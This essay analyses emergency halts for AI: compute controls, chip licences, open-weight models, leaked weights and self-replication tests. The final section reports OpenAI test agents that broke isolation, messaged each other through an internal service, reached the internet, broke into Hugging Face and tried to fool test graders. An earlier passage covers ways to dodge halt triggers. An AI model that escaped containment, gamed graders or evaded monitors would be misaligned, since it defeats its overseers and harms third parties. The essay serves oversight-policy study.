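Nobody can hide a fall in a public index like the S&P 500, but the signs of an AI emergency are scattered across different organisations. A provider has records of what its agents did, the company under attack has records of unusual logins, and a data centre operator can see traffic and power use. Each set may look harmless on its own, and its owner may have commercial or legal reasons not to share it. An opponent will also try to keep suspicious activity out of the records. The AI Kill Switch Act would make concealment from monitoring a ground for a halt, but somebody would have to discover the concealment first.

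Even good monitoring produces many false alarms when real attacks are rare. Suppose a provider runs a million agent tasks a day, one of which is a break-in, and its software catches 99 per cent of break-ins but wrongly flags one harmless task in a thousand. It will raise about 1,000 alarms a day, of which at most one is real. The false alarms are tolerable if each pauses only the task that caused it, because the affected customers just wait for someone to check. If any alarm could halt the whole service, the service would hardly ever run.

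Combining many signs into one index doesn't necessarily help. In the 1980s the Soviet Union built a system called VRYAN to estimate the likelihood of a surprise American attack. It used indicators such as the amount of blood in blood banks and the whereabouts of senior leaders. According to Scharre, KGB agents had an incentive to send in reports, so they filled the system with bogus data.

In 1983 a Soviet early-warning satellite mistook sunlight on clouds for five missile launches. The officer on duty, Stanislav Petrov, doubted that a real attack would involve so few missiles. He checked with the radar stations, which had detected nothing, and reported a malfunction. Scharre notes that the US military now wants two independent ways of detecting a launch, such as satellites and radar. An AI halt could likewise require evidence from both the provider and the victim. That would reduce false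 alarms, but an opponent could then avoid the halt by fooling either one.

An attacker who knows a fixed trigger's threshold can also exploit it, either by staying just below it or by faking an emergency to shut down a service that a hospital depends on.

Gruetzemacher's framework does not cover detection or verification, a limitation he acknowledges. The gap is serious because his ladder relies on verification for the most drastic measures and for deciding when to lift any measure. He also describes accidents in which AI systems embedded in infrastructure reinforce each other in ways that look like deliberate resistance. Responders who misread such an accident might keep restrictions in place for weeks when a short pause would have been enough.

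### What a halt can still do

Scharre's argument rules out a pause imposed on both sides of a war, but a military can still stop its own weapons. He told 80,000 Hours that he would like "human circuit breakers" in military AI, meaning limits beyond which a system cannot continue until a person approves. An AI provider has the same power over its own servers. A company whose agents have broken into someone else's network, as OpenAI's did in July 2026, doesn't need a treaty to stop them. The argument also doesn't count against automatic halts for accidental cascades, which Gruetzemacher himself recommends.

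A halt may only delay a real opponent, but the delay can be valuable. Suppose a provider cuts off an attacker, who needs twelve hours to set up another model. The second attempt may fail if the victim spends those hours changing passwords and repairing the weakness that let the attacker in, but the halt achieves little if the victim does nothing. Such inaction is common enough to worry about. Scharre points out that many organisations fail to install fixes that are already available.

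Gruetzemacher also thinks delaying a very capable AI could matter. A system that has just escaped may not have any backups yet, so halting it then could prevent it from becoming much harder to remove. But the evidence is also likely to be weakest then, and waiting for proof could mean missing the chance. It therefore makes sense for a provider to pause a few suspicious agents on weak evidence, because pausing them by mistake would do little harm.

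## The case for halting computing power instead of services

If someone runs a stolen or open-weight model on rented machines, its developer can't stop them by closing an account. But the model still needs chips and electricity, which someone has to supply. Supporters of compute halts would therefore stop the hardware, whatever model runs on it. They see the supply of advanced chips and the large data centres that house them as the nearest thing AI has to a stock exchange.

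### Why chips are easier to control than models

*Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024) bases its argument on four properties of compute. Many later proposals build on that argument.

Compute is detectable, because training or serving a leading model takes thousands of specialised chips, in buildings that can cover several football fields and need a lot of power and cooling. It is excludable, meaning whoever holds a chip can keep others from using it. It is quantifiable, since an inspector can count chips and look up their speed. Few firms make it. When the paper came out, Nvidia designed over 90 per cent of the processors that data centres use for AI, and the Taiwanese company TSMC manufactured most of the advanced ones. TSMC in turn depended on machines that only the Dutch company ASML could build.

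A weights file is much harder to control than a chip. Copying the file takes almost no effort, and the owner may not notice because the original is still there. A chip can be in only one place, and while one customer is using its full capacity, nobody else can use it.

However, Sastry and colleagues make this case mainly for controlling how developers train models. They concede that a single copy of a finished model runs on relatively little hardware and is very hard to find. That weakens the case for halting computing power in an emergency, which usually involves finished models. The case still has some force because most large-scale use of leading models happens in a fairly small number of big data centres.

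Those data centres also have few owners. Google alone holds about a quarter of the world's AI compute, equal to around 5 million Nvidia H100 chips, according to *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026) by the research group Epoch AI. Epoch AI estimates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle together owned 71 per cent at the end of 2025, up from 63 per cent in early 2024. Chinese companies owned just over 5 per cent, not counting smuggled chips or computing power they rent abroad.

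### Suspending a customer

Most of these owners rent out chips over the internet, so they can lock out a customer without sending anyone to the building. A suspension can reach people whom a service halt cannot. If a criminal rents 16 chips to run an open-weight model, the cloud company can cut them off without knowing which model they are running.

Sastry and colleagues suggest that cloud companies could demand safety audits before a large deployment and restrict access if a customer seems to break the rules. But a cloud company loses money when it suspends a customer, so Sastry and colleagues would rather have regulators set the conditions and companies only enforce them.

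Suspension works less well against the largest AI developers. OpenAI rents computing power mainly from Microsoft, Oracle and CoreWeave, so cutting it off would take at least three companies acting together. Google's models run mostly on Google's own chips, so only Google, or a government with the power to give it orders, could suspend them.

Cloud companies also need to know who their customers are. A rule that the US Commerce Department released on 16 November 2026 requires data centres to check who owns or controls their customers. It also requires an export licence for advanced chips if a data centre will give companies from China, Russia and certain other countries more computing power than about 750 H100s, as The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026) reports. The ownership checks would help with a suspension, but they don't show what a customer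 is running.

### Shutting down a cluster

A data centre's operator can also disconnect a cluster (a group of chips wired together to work as one) from the network or the power supply. Without a network, an agent can't reach anyone outside, although the chips keep computing. Cutting the power stops the computing but also erases the machines' working memory, which investigators may need. Either way, the model's weights stay on the disks.

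In *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities*, Barnett, Scher and Abecassis (2025) of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) consider what authorities would need for an emergency shutdown. MIRI wants governments to stop the development of AI far smarter than humans. The paper's examples of an emergency are an AI that has escaped human control and a criminal who uses AI for a large cyberattack.

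Responders would first have to find the hardware the system is running on, for example by tracing the network address it is acting from. To keep the system from spreading, cloud companies, online financial services and freelance-work websites could check their customers' identities more strictly. If the system is only in data centres, Barnett and colleagues think shutting it down would be fairly straightforward technically. If it has spread to personal computers, they don't know whether anyone could stop it. Their ideas for further research include switching off parts of the electricity grid and using weapons that disable electronics over a wide area.

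They also want circuit breakers in systems that AI might disrupt, such as power grids, supply chains and stock markets. These breakers would limit the damage without stopping any AI.

The paper grades each technique by how ready it is. Data-centre controls, such as kill switches for chips, get the highest grade, meaning no technological hurdles remain. Mechanisms inside the chips get the lowest, meaning there isn't even a working prototype. The grades are preliminary estimates and don't account for the law. An operator needs to know who may order a shutdown and whether a particular order is genuine. In the United Kingdom, a power over data centres is so far only a proposed amendment.

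### A licence that runs out

A chip could also stop by itself. Under "offline licensing", an idea from earlier researchers, a chip runs only while it has an up-to-date digital licence. *Near-Term Enforcement of AI Chip Export Controls* (Petrie, 2024) works out a simple version of this idea.

The issuer could be the chip's manufacturer or a regulator. Sastry and colleagues imagine a regulator approving each renewal and the manufacturer handling the administration. The issuer signs the licence with a secret key, a long number that nobody else has. The chip contains a matching public key, which can be used to check a signature but not to create one. A security module on the chip uses this key to check that the signature is genuine, and also checks that the licence belongs to this chip and has not expired. The chip doesn't need a permanent internet connection because its operator can fetch each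 renewal and load it by hand.

When the licence expires, the chip shuts down or slows down. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026), a review of such proposals, describes a RAND design in which the chip drops to 1 per cent of its normal performance. Intel already sells something similar, Intel On Demand, which lets customers pay to unlock features of a processor. In an emergency, though, even 1 per cent may be too much, because 10,000 slowed chips could still do the work of 100 at full speed.

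The issuer halts the chips by not renewing their licences. This has a big advantage over a stop command, which an uncooperative operator could block by unplugging a cable. Chips that lose contact with the issuer can't get new licences, so they stop, as Gruetzemacher wanted for halting systems in general. The disadvantage is that the chips can keep running until their current licences expire.

Suppose a data centre has 7,200 chips. Each chip renews its licence when the old one expires, and the expiry times are spread evenly. At noon on Monday, the issuer stops renewing licences.

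| Time since the last renewal | Chips stopped, one-day licence | Chips stopped, thirty-day licence |
|---|---|---|
| 1 hour | 300 | 10 |
| 12 hours | 3,600 | 120 |
| 1 day | 7,200 | 240 |
| 15 days | 7,200 | 3,600 |
| 30 days | 7,200 | 7,200 |

The whole data centre is down by noon on Tuesday if its chips run on one-day licences. If the licences last thirty days, 97 per cent of the chips are still running then, and the shutdown is far too slow for an attack that takes hours.

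Large models may fail somewhat sooner because one copy often needs several chips. If each copy runs on eight chips and fails when any one of them stops, about half the copies would fail within two hours under the one-day licence and within two and a half days under the thirty-day one. But the operator could regroup the remaining chips and keep most of the copies running.

Short licences make accidental outages worse. A broken licence server stops chips in the same way as a deliberate halt. If the issuer's servers went down for 12 hours, half the chips on one-day licences would stop, compared with fewer than 2 per cent of those on thirty-day licences. Chips could avoid this by renewing early. If a chip with a one-day licence renewed every 12 hours, it would always have at least 12 hours left, and a 12-hour outage would do no harm. But a deliberate halt would also have no effect for the first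 12 hours.

In "How to not build AGI", a chapter of his AI policy essay *Keep the Future Human*, the physicist Anthony Aguirre proposes licensing models in increments so short that withholding the next one amounts to switching the model off. Such short increments would be best for emergencies, but they would make the data centre depend on the licence server almost as much as on its electricity.

A licence could also limit the number of operations instead of the time. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (2025) describes a licence that covers a set number of operations, after which the chip needs a new key. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) presents such quotas as a "pause button" for AI development that uses a lot of computing power. These quotas are less suitable for emergencies, because the time before a chip stops depends on how heavily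 it is used. A quota that lasts a day at full speed lasts four days at a quarter of the speed, so an operator who expects a halt could ration it.

### What exists so far

The best-known plan for such chips is *Secure, Governable Chips* (2024), from Scharre's think tank, the Center for a New American Security (CNAS). It would put a security module on every high-performance AI chip for data centres and, where the rules require it, allow the chip to run only with a licence. CNAS wanted to start with a software update for exported chips. Later chips would show signs of tampering, and eventually they would resist it.

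CNAS pointed out that much of the technology was already in use. iPhones, for example, have hardware that blocks unauthorised apps. The technology still lacked protection against a well-funded attacker who has the chip in hand, because manufacturers don't usually design for that. CNAS estimated that leading firms could close the gap with 18 months to four years of work.

There had been some progress before the proposal. In November 2023, researchers at the Future of Life Institute and the company Mithril Security showed how the security module of an Intel processor could restrict the use of an AI model, according to a *Wired* news story from January 2024. Nvidia's training chips already contained secure modules. But more than two years later, Axios' *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes* still described the licence as a proposal in need of hardening. Even if a chipmaker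 finished a design tomorrow, manufacturing the new chips would take years, and replacing the old ones would take longer.

Tracking chips is closer to being practical than stopping them. One method measures how long a chip takes to answer a signal from a server in a known place. Because no signal travels faster than light, a quick answer proves that the chip is nearby. *The AI Arms Race Has a Tracking Problem* (Dorsey, 2026) reports that developers have demonstrated this on H100s.

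The Chip Security Act would require exporters of AI chips to have a way to detect whether the chips have been smuggled to a country such as China. A House committee approved it on 26 March 2026, according to Bloomberg Government's *Chip Security Bill Advances in House After Super Micro Case* (2026). That month, the US semiconductor industry's trade association called the requirements "potentially infeasible". But Representative Bill Foster, who supports the bill, says Nvidia's staff told him privately that the company could meet them, as Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026) reports. Nvidia has not confirmed his account.

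According to Eastland's *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia*, congressional leaders agreed in early December 2026 to put the act into the annual defence bill. Congress had not yet passed that bill, but it has passed one every year for half a century.

The act would not create a way to halt computing power, at least in the wording that Representative Bill Huizenga offered in June in his *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33* (2026). Under that text, nothing in the act directs the government to require a mechanism that could hinder a chip's functioning, "such as a kill switch", and the requirements don't apply to chips inside the United States. CAIS Action Fund's *The Chip Security Act*, a campaign page in favour of the bill, overstates this by saying the bill forbids kill switches, since a manufacturer could still choose to build one. In an emergency, the act might help responders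 find an exported chip, but they would need some other way to stop it.

### How a data centre differs from an exchange

An exchange mainly matches orders to buy and sell, so little besides trading stops when it halts, but a data centre runs many unrelated jobs. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI used only 10 to 15 per cent of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, and that the best-funded AI developers together probably used less than half. As Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners* explains, Google and Meta also use AI chips to choose which posts and advertisements people see, and cloud companies rent chips to all kinds of customers. Suspending one customer is much closer to pausing a single stock, because halting a whole building would also hit many people who have nothing to do with the emergency.

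Exchanges also halt trading at thresholds published in advance. A data centre belongs to a private company, whose contracts may let it suspend a customer but don't commit it to doing so at a threshold that outsiders can check. Such a rule would be hard to write, because the owner often can't see what its tenants' chips are doing.

Acting alone, the US government could probably halt more of the world's AI compute than any other government could, since all five of the largest owners are American. However, some of those companies' data centres are abroad, where local law also applies, and an American order does not bind Chinese owners.

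In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues estimate that if the United States paused AI development alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months. They propose an agreement led by the United States and China. Any cluster with more computing power than 16 H100s, which cost about $500,000 in 2025, would have to be in a monitored facility. Inspectors would work on site until chips can reliably report on their own use.

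The agreement that Scher and colleagues propose would be the closest equivalent to a halt that covers every stock exchange. But it is meant to prevent the training of more capable models, and would let people keep using existing ones. Countries would have to agree separately on when to stop a model that is already running. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that even their proposed agreement does not yet have the political will behind it.

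### Protecting the stop itself

Any mechanism that can stop chips remotely is a target. Nvidia has said it wants no backdoors, kill switches or spyware in its products. The Center for Cybersecurity Policy, arguing against the Chip Security Act, warns that attackers could exploit a flaw in a chip's security mechanism to disable chips in hospitals or critical infrastructure. Sastry and colleagues say an AI system working against its developers might do the same. They think remote enforcement may be justified only if the expected harm from AI is extremely high.

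A thief with the issuer's secret key could forge licences and keep chips running through a halt. To stop other people's chips, an attacker would have to prevent renewals by taking over the issuer or knocking out its servers. Shorter licences allow a faster halt, but they also make this kind of sabotage easier. If chips renew only when their licences expire, a day without renewals would stop every chip with a one-day licence, while thirty-day licences would give the issuer weeks to recover.

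A government that controls the licence issuer could coerce an ally without any break-in, by threatening to let the ally's licences lapse during a trade dispute. Countries that fear this might buy chips elsewhere, and a halt would then reach fewer of the world's chips.

As a safeguard, Sastry and colleagues suggest that chips could require signatures from several parties, such as a regulator, an independent auditor and an international body. They compare this to the locks on nuclear weapons that need more than one authorised person to open. They also warn that requiring every party to sign would give each one a veto.

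Suppose five bodies share the power to license chips. If all five must sign, a forger has to steal five keys, but any one body can stop the chips by refusing. If any three signatures are enough, forging a licence takes three keys and stopping the chips takes three refusals. If any two are enough, forging a licence takes only two keys and stopping the chips takes four refusals. Three out of five seems a reasonable compromise, although three separate bodies would have to agree in an emergency before the chips stopped.

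Shared signatures don't help if an attacker can disable the check inside the chip. Petrie's later paper, *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute* (2025), proposes preventing this with thousands of small security blocks spread across the chip. Each block checks the licence separately and controls circuitry the chip needs, so breaking one doesn't bypass the others. An update to existing chips would be quicker to introduce, but physical attacks might defeat it. CNAS would allow such early versions on exported chips as an extra precaution, but it wants the US government to pay outside researchers to look for flaws before anyone relies on them against a determined opponent. The first step would be a public prize for breaking the security of today's AI chips.

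## How many copies a halt can reach

When OpenAI or Google stops one of its closed models, it stops every copy. The copies may be spread over several data centres, as Vox points out for Claude and ChatGPT, but one company controls the software that runs them all. That company can halt the service from one point, just as a stock exchange can halt trading. Most of the leading models are closed. TecAdmin's *November 2026 AI Models* (2026) lists eight that Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and Alibaba released that month, and nobody outside those companies can download any of them.

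A halt at a single chokepoint can't reach every copy of a model once the developer has published it, someone has leaked or stolen it, or the model has copied itself elsewhere. Developers publish models all the time, leaks have happened occasionally, and models have so far copied themselves successfully only in tests.

### Published weights

In October 2026 the French company Mistral published on Hugging Face the weights of a model with a trillion parameters, the numbers in the weights file (Stanciuc 2026, *Mistral releases open weights for its 1 trillion-parameter Large 4 model*). Chinese developers such as Moonshot, Z.ai and DeepSeek have published the weights of comparable or larger models.

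Once someone has downloaded a model's weights, the developer has little control over that copy. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) tests AI models for the US government. For its *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), it downloaded the weights from Hugging Face and ran them on its own cloud servers, without using Z.ai's service. If Z.ai had shut down all its own systems halfway through, the tests would have continued, and a copy run by a criminal would also have kept working.

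Hugging Face could delete a model's weights, which would stop new downloads from that site. But people who had already downloaded the weights would keep their copies, and any of them could upload the weights somewhere else. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from the UK's AI Security Institute, notes that a developer who publishes weights permanently gives up the ability to monitor users, ban them or withdraw the model.

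A halt could still stop much of the use of an open-weight model. Many customers pay a hosting company, such as Fireworks or Together, to run the model for them. If a government ordered the large hosts to stop serving the model, those customers would lose access within hours. People with private copies could keep using it, and anyone planning a serious crime has good reason to have one.

### What would still be running

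How much this matters depends on how good the remaining models are. Epoch AI combines many tests into a single capability index. In May 2026 it found that the best open-weight models had trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months since January. The gap was 8 points on the index, about as much as OpenAI gained between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5.

AISI looked only at attacks on computer networks. It gave the models 70 short tasks, ranging from ones a data analyst might manage to ones that need ten years' experience in the field. GLM-5.2, which Z.ai released in June 2026, did about as well on these as the best closed models of four months earlier. AISI also runs a long exercise called "The Last Ones", in which a model attempts a 32-step attack on a simulated company network of about 20 machines. AISI estimates that this would take a human expert 20 hours. GLM-5.2 got only as far as a closed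 model released almost seven months before it. From these results, AISI estimates an overall lag behind closed models of four to seven months, down from six to ten months for most of 2025.

AISI treats the long exercise as weaker evidence because it has few such exercises and a model can get stuck for reasons unrelated to hacking skill. AISI also thinks it slightly underestimated the open-weight models, since it made no special effort to elicit their best performance. The simulated network has no defenders trying to remove the intruder.

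Other estimates of the lag differ. CAISI (2026) put DeepSeek V4 Pro about eight months behind in general capability, while it was five months behind on AISI's short tasks. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* gives a lag of six to seven months on cyber tasks for GLM-5.3, the successor to the model that AISI tested.

| Measured by | What it measured | Lag of the open-weight models |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, May 2026 | General capability, best open-weight models since January | 4 months on average |
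| CAISI, May 2026 | General capability, DeepSeek V4 Pro | About 8 months |
| CAISI, July 2026 | General capability, GLM-5.2 | About 6 months |
| AISI, July 2026 | Cyber tasks, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4 Pro | 4 to 7 months |
| Epoch AI, October 2026 | Cyber tasks, GLM-5.3 | 6 to 7 months |

These figures come from different tests, so the table doesn't show whether the gap is growing or shrinking. *How far behind are open models*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, argues that public tests understate the gap by almost a factor of two. That is plausible, since developers can prepare for public tests. Hugging Face, whose business depends on open models, puts the lag at only two to five months, according to AIAIAI.FYI's *Open source*. About six months seems a reasonable working estimate, with a wide margin of error.

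So if every leading provider halted its services tomorrow, the world would still have roughly the AI of last spring or summer. The halt would not help in many emergencies, because last summer's models can already write convincing fraudulent emails or break into a badly defended network.

But a few months can matter a great deal when capabilities jump. AISI and CAISI jointly tested Moonshot's Kimi K3 in July 2026, shortly before the planned release of its weights. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reports that K3 reached step 17 of the attack "The Last Ones" on average and completed it in one run out of ten. The best closed models averaged 28.5 steps. On 41 real flaws in the software behind the Chrome browser, K3 never achieved the most serious kind of break-in, while the best closed models achieved it on an average of 20. At that point, halting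 a handful of closed services would have removed this level of ability from practically everyone.

The chokepoint for a new capability therefore lasts only from the day a closed model first has the capability until an open-weight model catches up. A stock exchange doesn't have this problem, because nobody else will soon be running a nearly identical one. AISI sees the lag as time for defenders to prepare, and anyone who wants to rely on a halt has the same time limit.

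### The hardware that one copy needs

Someone who has a copy of a model's weights may not have the hardware to run it. Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters stored at about 4 bits each, which the cloud company Northflank calculates takes 1.4 terabytes. No ordinary computer has nearly that much fast memory. An H100 GPU has 80 gigabytes, so the weights alone would need 18 of them.

Running a single copy of Moonshot's Kimi K3 takes at least eight chips. vLLM, a project that makes a widely used free program for running models, ‌gives the minimum in *Kimi K3* as eight of Nvidia's GB300 chips or eight of AMD's MI350X or MI355X. Northflank reports that Moonshot recommends 64 or more chips, but that recommendation is for a business with many customers.

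A single installation can also run many agents at once. One of vLLM's tested set-ups uses two servers with eight AMD chips each and handles 48 users at a time. Someone who counts copies during an emergency may therefore undercount agents by a factor of dozens.

Smaller models need less hardware. vLLM's *Kimi K2 Thinking* lists eight H200 GPUs as enough to run an earlier Moonshot model with a trillion parameters. Users can shrink a model further after its release. *Kimi K2.6 REAM-25%* describes another Moonshot model that somebody cut from about 555 gigabytes to 422, so that it runs on four H200s instead of eight, with some loss of quality. Epoch AI found in August 2025 that models small enough to run on a home computer with a good gaming card matched the best closed models from at most a year earlier.

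Eight data-centre chips of the H100 class cost around $250,000, based on the 2025 price of about $500,000 for 16 H100s. A university department, a medium-sized company or a successful gang of fraudsters can afford that, and renting the chips is far cheaper. Nvidia is not the only supplier. K3 also runs on AMD's chips, and vLLM links to a version for Huawei's Ascend chips, which the United States cannot switch off or block from export.

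The eight GB300s that run one copy of K3 have about the computing power of 20 H100s. If Google's 5 million H100-equivalents are a quarter of the world's AI compute, that is about a millionth of the total, so a copy is very hard to find by looking for unusually large users of hardware. The new US rule on data centres has a threshold of about 750 H100s, so a customer could run 37 copies of K3 without needing a licence under it. The international agreement that Scher and colleagues propose is stricter, with a threshold of 16 H100s. It would cover a copy of K3 but not the older model on eight H200s, which count as only eight H100s because an H200 has more memory than an H100 but computes no faster.

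### Leaked and stolen weights

Model weights have leaked before. In February 2023 Meta gave the weights of its first LLaMA model to approved researchers, and within about a week somebody had posted them online. Meta asked websites to take them down, but people all over the world already had copies. In January 2024 Mistral's chief executive confirmed that a customer's employee had leaked one of the company's models. Neither model was dangerous, and both companies later published far better ones, so nobody had much reason to chase the copies.

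No leading developer has publicly confirmed the theft of a current flagship model's weights. That doesn't rule one out, because a company may not notice a theft and a government that has stolen a model has good reason to keep quiet. *Securing AI Model Weights* (Nevo et al., RAND, 2024) lists 38 distinct ways an attacker might get at a developer's weights. Barnett and colleagues give weight protection only their middle grade for readiness, meaning that a lot of work remains.

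A stolen closed model would be a harder case than a published one in one respect, because it would not lag behind the best closed models. Halting the developer's service would cut off its customers but leave the thief with the best model in the world. The case would be easier in another respect, because a published model may have thousands of private users, while a thief who wants to keep an advantage won't hand out copies. If investigators can find the one data centre where the stolen copy runs, and its owner or government cooperates, a compute halt could stop it completely. That would no longer be possible if the thief sold the weights or posted them online.

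Barnett and colleagues mention one technical remedy, which is to build models that run only on particular hardware, so that stolen weights are of little use elsewhere. They give it their lowest readiness grade.

A rival can also copy much of a model's ability without having its weights. In distillation, a developer trains its own model on the answers of a better one. The White House science adviser, Michael Kratsios, has accused Moonshot of distilling Anthropic's models, according to The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*. Whether or not he is right, a distilled model is a separate file that the rival owns. Halting the original prevents further distillation but doesn't affect the model the rival has already trained.

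### Models that copy themselves

A model that copied itself would worry people most, because the copies might make more copies and resist being stopped. The evidence about self-copying comes from tests, since there is no well-documented case of a leading closed model moving its own weights to outside hardware and running there by itself.

The most detailed set of tests is AISI's *RepliBench* (Black, Cooper Stickland et al., 2025), which divides self-replication into four abilities: getting money and computing power, copying the weights out, starting the copy on new hardware, and staying there for a long time. AISI tested five models on its 86 tasks, which fall into 20 groups. Claude 3.7 Sonnet did best. In 15 of the 20 groups, it had a better than even chance of completing a task at least once in ten attempts. On the hardest version of each group, this was true of 9 groups.

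The models could rent a server and copy out weights that had only simple protection. They had trouble with identity checks and with keeping an installation running reliably. AISI concluded that none of the five was a credible threat yet, although they were improving quickly. Its *Frontier AI Trends Report* (December 2025) put the success rate on such tests at 5 per cent in 2023 and 60 per cent in 2025. Both sets of results are limited because the tests take the steps separately and in simplified surroundings. A real escape requires all of them in a row, and one failure may alert somebody.

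A newer study, *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate* (2026), combines the steps. Palisade Research, a non-profit that tests AI for dangerous abilities, had agents break into deliberately insecure test machines and start a working copy of a model there. A small open-weight model from Alibaba succeeded in 33 per cent of attempts. Claude Opus 4.6 succeeded in 81 per cent, but it was copying an Alibaba model too, because agents that use Claude have no access to Claude's weights.

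That detail matters more for halts than the percentages do. The chokepoint on a closed model holds as long as the model can't access its own weights, however skilled it is at the remaining steps. An open-weight model can download its weights or get them from anyone who has them. So for now, self-copying is most feasible for models that are already beyond their developers' control. It would make their copies multiply faster and without anyone deciding to make them, which is a different problem from a new model escaping its developer's control.

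The size of the weights also limits copying. Sending 1.4 terabytes over a connection of one gigabit per second takes just over three hours, which is quick for an attacker but long enough for a watchful operator to notice. Some developers deliberately slow such transfers. Anthropic, for instance, introduced limits in 2025 on how fast data can leave the systems that hold its weights. The copy also has to arrive somewhere with eight suitable chips that nobody is monitoring. The test machines in Palisade's study had the necessary hardware, but most insecure computers on the internet do not.

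### How fast the copies could return

If a halt stops most copies and misses a few, the number may grow back. Suppose it stops a share *f* of all copies, and the rest double every *d* days. The old number returns after

*d* × log₂(1 / (1 − *f*)) days,

where log₂ gives the number of doublings. If 1,000 copies are running and the halt stops 90 per cent, 100 remain, and it takes 3.3 doublings to get back to 1,000. If the halt stops 99 per cent, 10 remain, and it takes 6.6 doublings. With a doubling every week, that means 23 days in the first case and 47 in the second.

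This is an illustration, since nobody has measured a doubling time for AI models outside a laboratory. For open-weight models, the doubling time would depend mostly on how many people want a replacement for the service that has just stopped. The formula is still useful for showing how much delay extra reach adds. Stopping 99 per cent of copies instead of 90 doubles the delay, while going from 99 to 99.9 adds only another 3.3 doublings, even though the last few copies are presumably the best hidden.

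The formula also assumes that there is always enough hardware. Suppose instead that the chips still open to this model could run only a certain number of copies, and that growth slows in proportion to how many of those chips are taken: when half are in use, the copies multiply at half the original rate. Starting again from 1,000 copies that double weekly when chips are plentiful, the old number returns after:

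| Hardware available | Halt stops 90 per cent | Halt stops 99 per cent |
|---|---|---|
| Unlimited | 23 days | 47 days |
| Enough for 2,000 copies | 30 days | 53 days |
| Enough for 1,100 copies | 47 days | 71 days |
| Enough for 500 copies | Never | Never |

Limiting the hardware to enough for 1,100 copies delays the return as much as raising the reach of the halt from 90 to 99 per cent, and is probably easier. Raising the reach requires finding private copies that their owners are hiding. Cloud companies could limit the hardware by refusing new rentals of eight or more chips to customers they can't identify, and chips with expiring licences could shrink the supply further.

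At 20 H100-equivalents each, 1,100 copies of K3 need about 22,000, or roughly 0.1 per cent of all AI compute. Other work occupies most of the rest, but capping K3 at 1,100 copies would still require nearly every owner of AI chips to keep the model off them. A single country that refused could easily have room for all 1,100. Scarcity would slow a thief or a self-copying model with little money much more than it would slow a state.

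How much a partial halt helps depends on whether the harm grows with the number of copies. When it does, as with mass fraud or automated searches for weak passwords, stopping 90 per cent of the copies prevents something like 90 per cent of the harm while the halt lasts. If the danger is that a model explains to one person how to make a weapon, one remaining copy can do nearly as much damage as a thousand, so stopping most of them helps very little.

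### Trying to reach every copy

*Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI* (Vermeer, 2025) examines three drastic responses to a hostile AI that has already spread around the world. A government could in principle carry out any of them alone and at short notice. The first is to detonate a nuclear weapon high above the ground, so that its electromagnetic pulse disables electronics over a wide area. The second is to shut down the whole internet. The third is to use a hunter AI, which Gruetzemacher also discusses.

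None of them is reliable, and all would do enormous damage, according to a summary of the study in Deep News' *No "Ultimate Weapon" Against AI?* (2025). A pulse would hit hospitals as well as data centres, and other nuclear powers might take it for the start of a war. The internet consists of tens of thousands of separately run networks with no common switch. A hunter AI would have to be released onto other people's machines, and its makers would need to be sure they could stop it afterwards.

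AI has no equivalent of the order that stops every US stock exchange at once, and it would be unwise to plan as if somebody will invent one in time. But Vermeer's analysis is about a system that has already spread everywhere, so it doesn't show that a halt is useless if it reaches only some of the copies.

Gruetzemacher doesn't require containment to destroy every copy, as long as neutralisation follows before normal services return. He says an AI would need data centres, networks, electricity, factories and robots to function worldwide, but some of these alone may be enough for it to survive in one place. On this view, a system reduced to a few scattered servers is a far smaller problem than one that can freely use several large data centres, even though the halt has not reached every copy.

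This reply depends on knowing roughly how many copies are left. For a closed model that has only just leaked, investigators might have a fair idea. For an open-weight model they would be guessing, and if they thought the halt had reached 99 per cent of copies when it had reached only 90, they would have half the time they expected. The reply also depends on how they use that time. In the example with weekly doubling, 23 days is long enough for cloud companies to check who has recently rented eight-chip servers, but much too short to add new security hardware to chips.

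## What a halt does to an attack already under way

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, the site where many developers publish open-weight models. The agents all ran on OpenAI's machines, so OpenAI could have stopped them all without asking anybody. It had several chances to do so. It let one run continue, then took an internal service offline but resumed the tests two days later, and shut everything down only after the attack was over.

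Most of what the public knows about OpenAI's side comes from a technical report the company published in August 2026. OpenAI has an interest in looking careful, but the report also includes decisions that reflect poorly on the company.

### What the agents were doing

The agents were working on ExploitGym, a set of 898 tasks that measures how well a model can find and exploit security flaws. OpenAI had switched off the usual safeguards to see the models' full abilities, and relied on isolation to keep the agents off the internet. Two models took part, one of which was GPT-5.6 Sol without the safeguards of its commercial version. The other, which did most of the damage, was a research model that OpenAI had trained to be persistent and did not intend to release.

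The tasks include 198 that no model has solved, some of which may be impossible. Agents that got stuck began looking for answers elsewhere. They left each other messages on an internal service that supplied software packages, and exploited flaws in that service to reach the internet. Some then inferred that Hugging Face might host the solutions.

The incident falls between an accidental and an adversarial loss of control. Nobody intended it, and the agents were only trying to pass a test, but they worked around barriers built to contain them. OpenAI found that the models sometimes tried to fool the software that grades the tests. It found little evidence that they tried to deceive human reviewers, and it reports no attempt to avoid a shutdown. The agents would therefore have resisted a halt less than a criminal would.

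### Two warnings and a restart

In late May, an internal team noticed agents using the message board and reaching the internet against the rules. OpenAI's account mentions no halt at that point.

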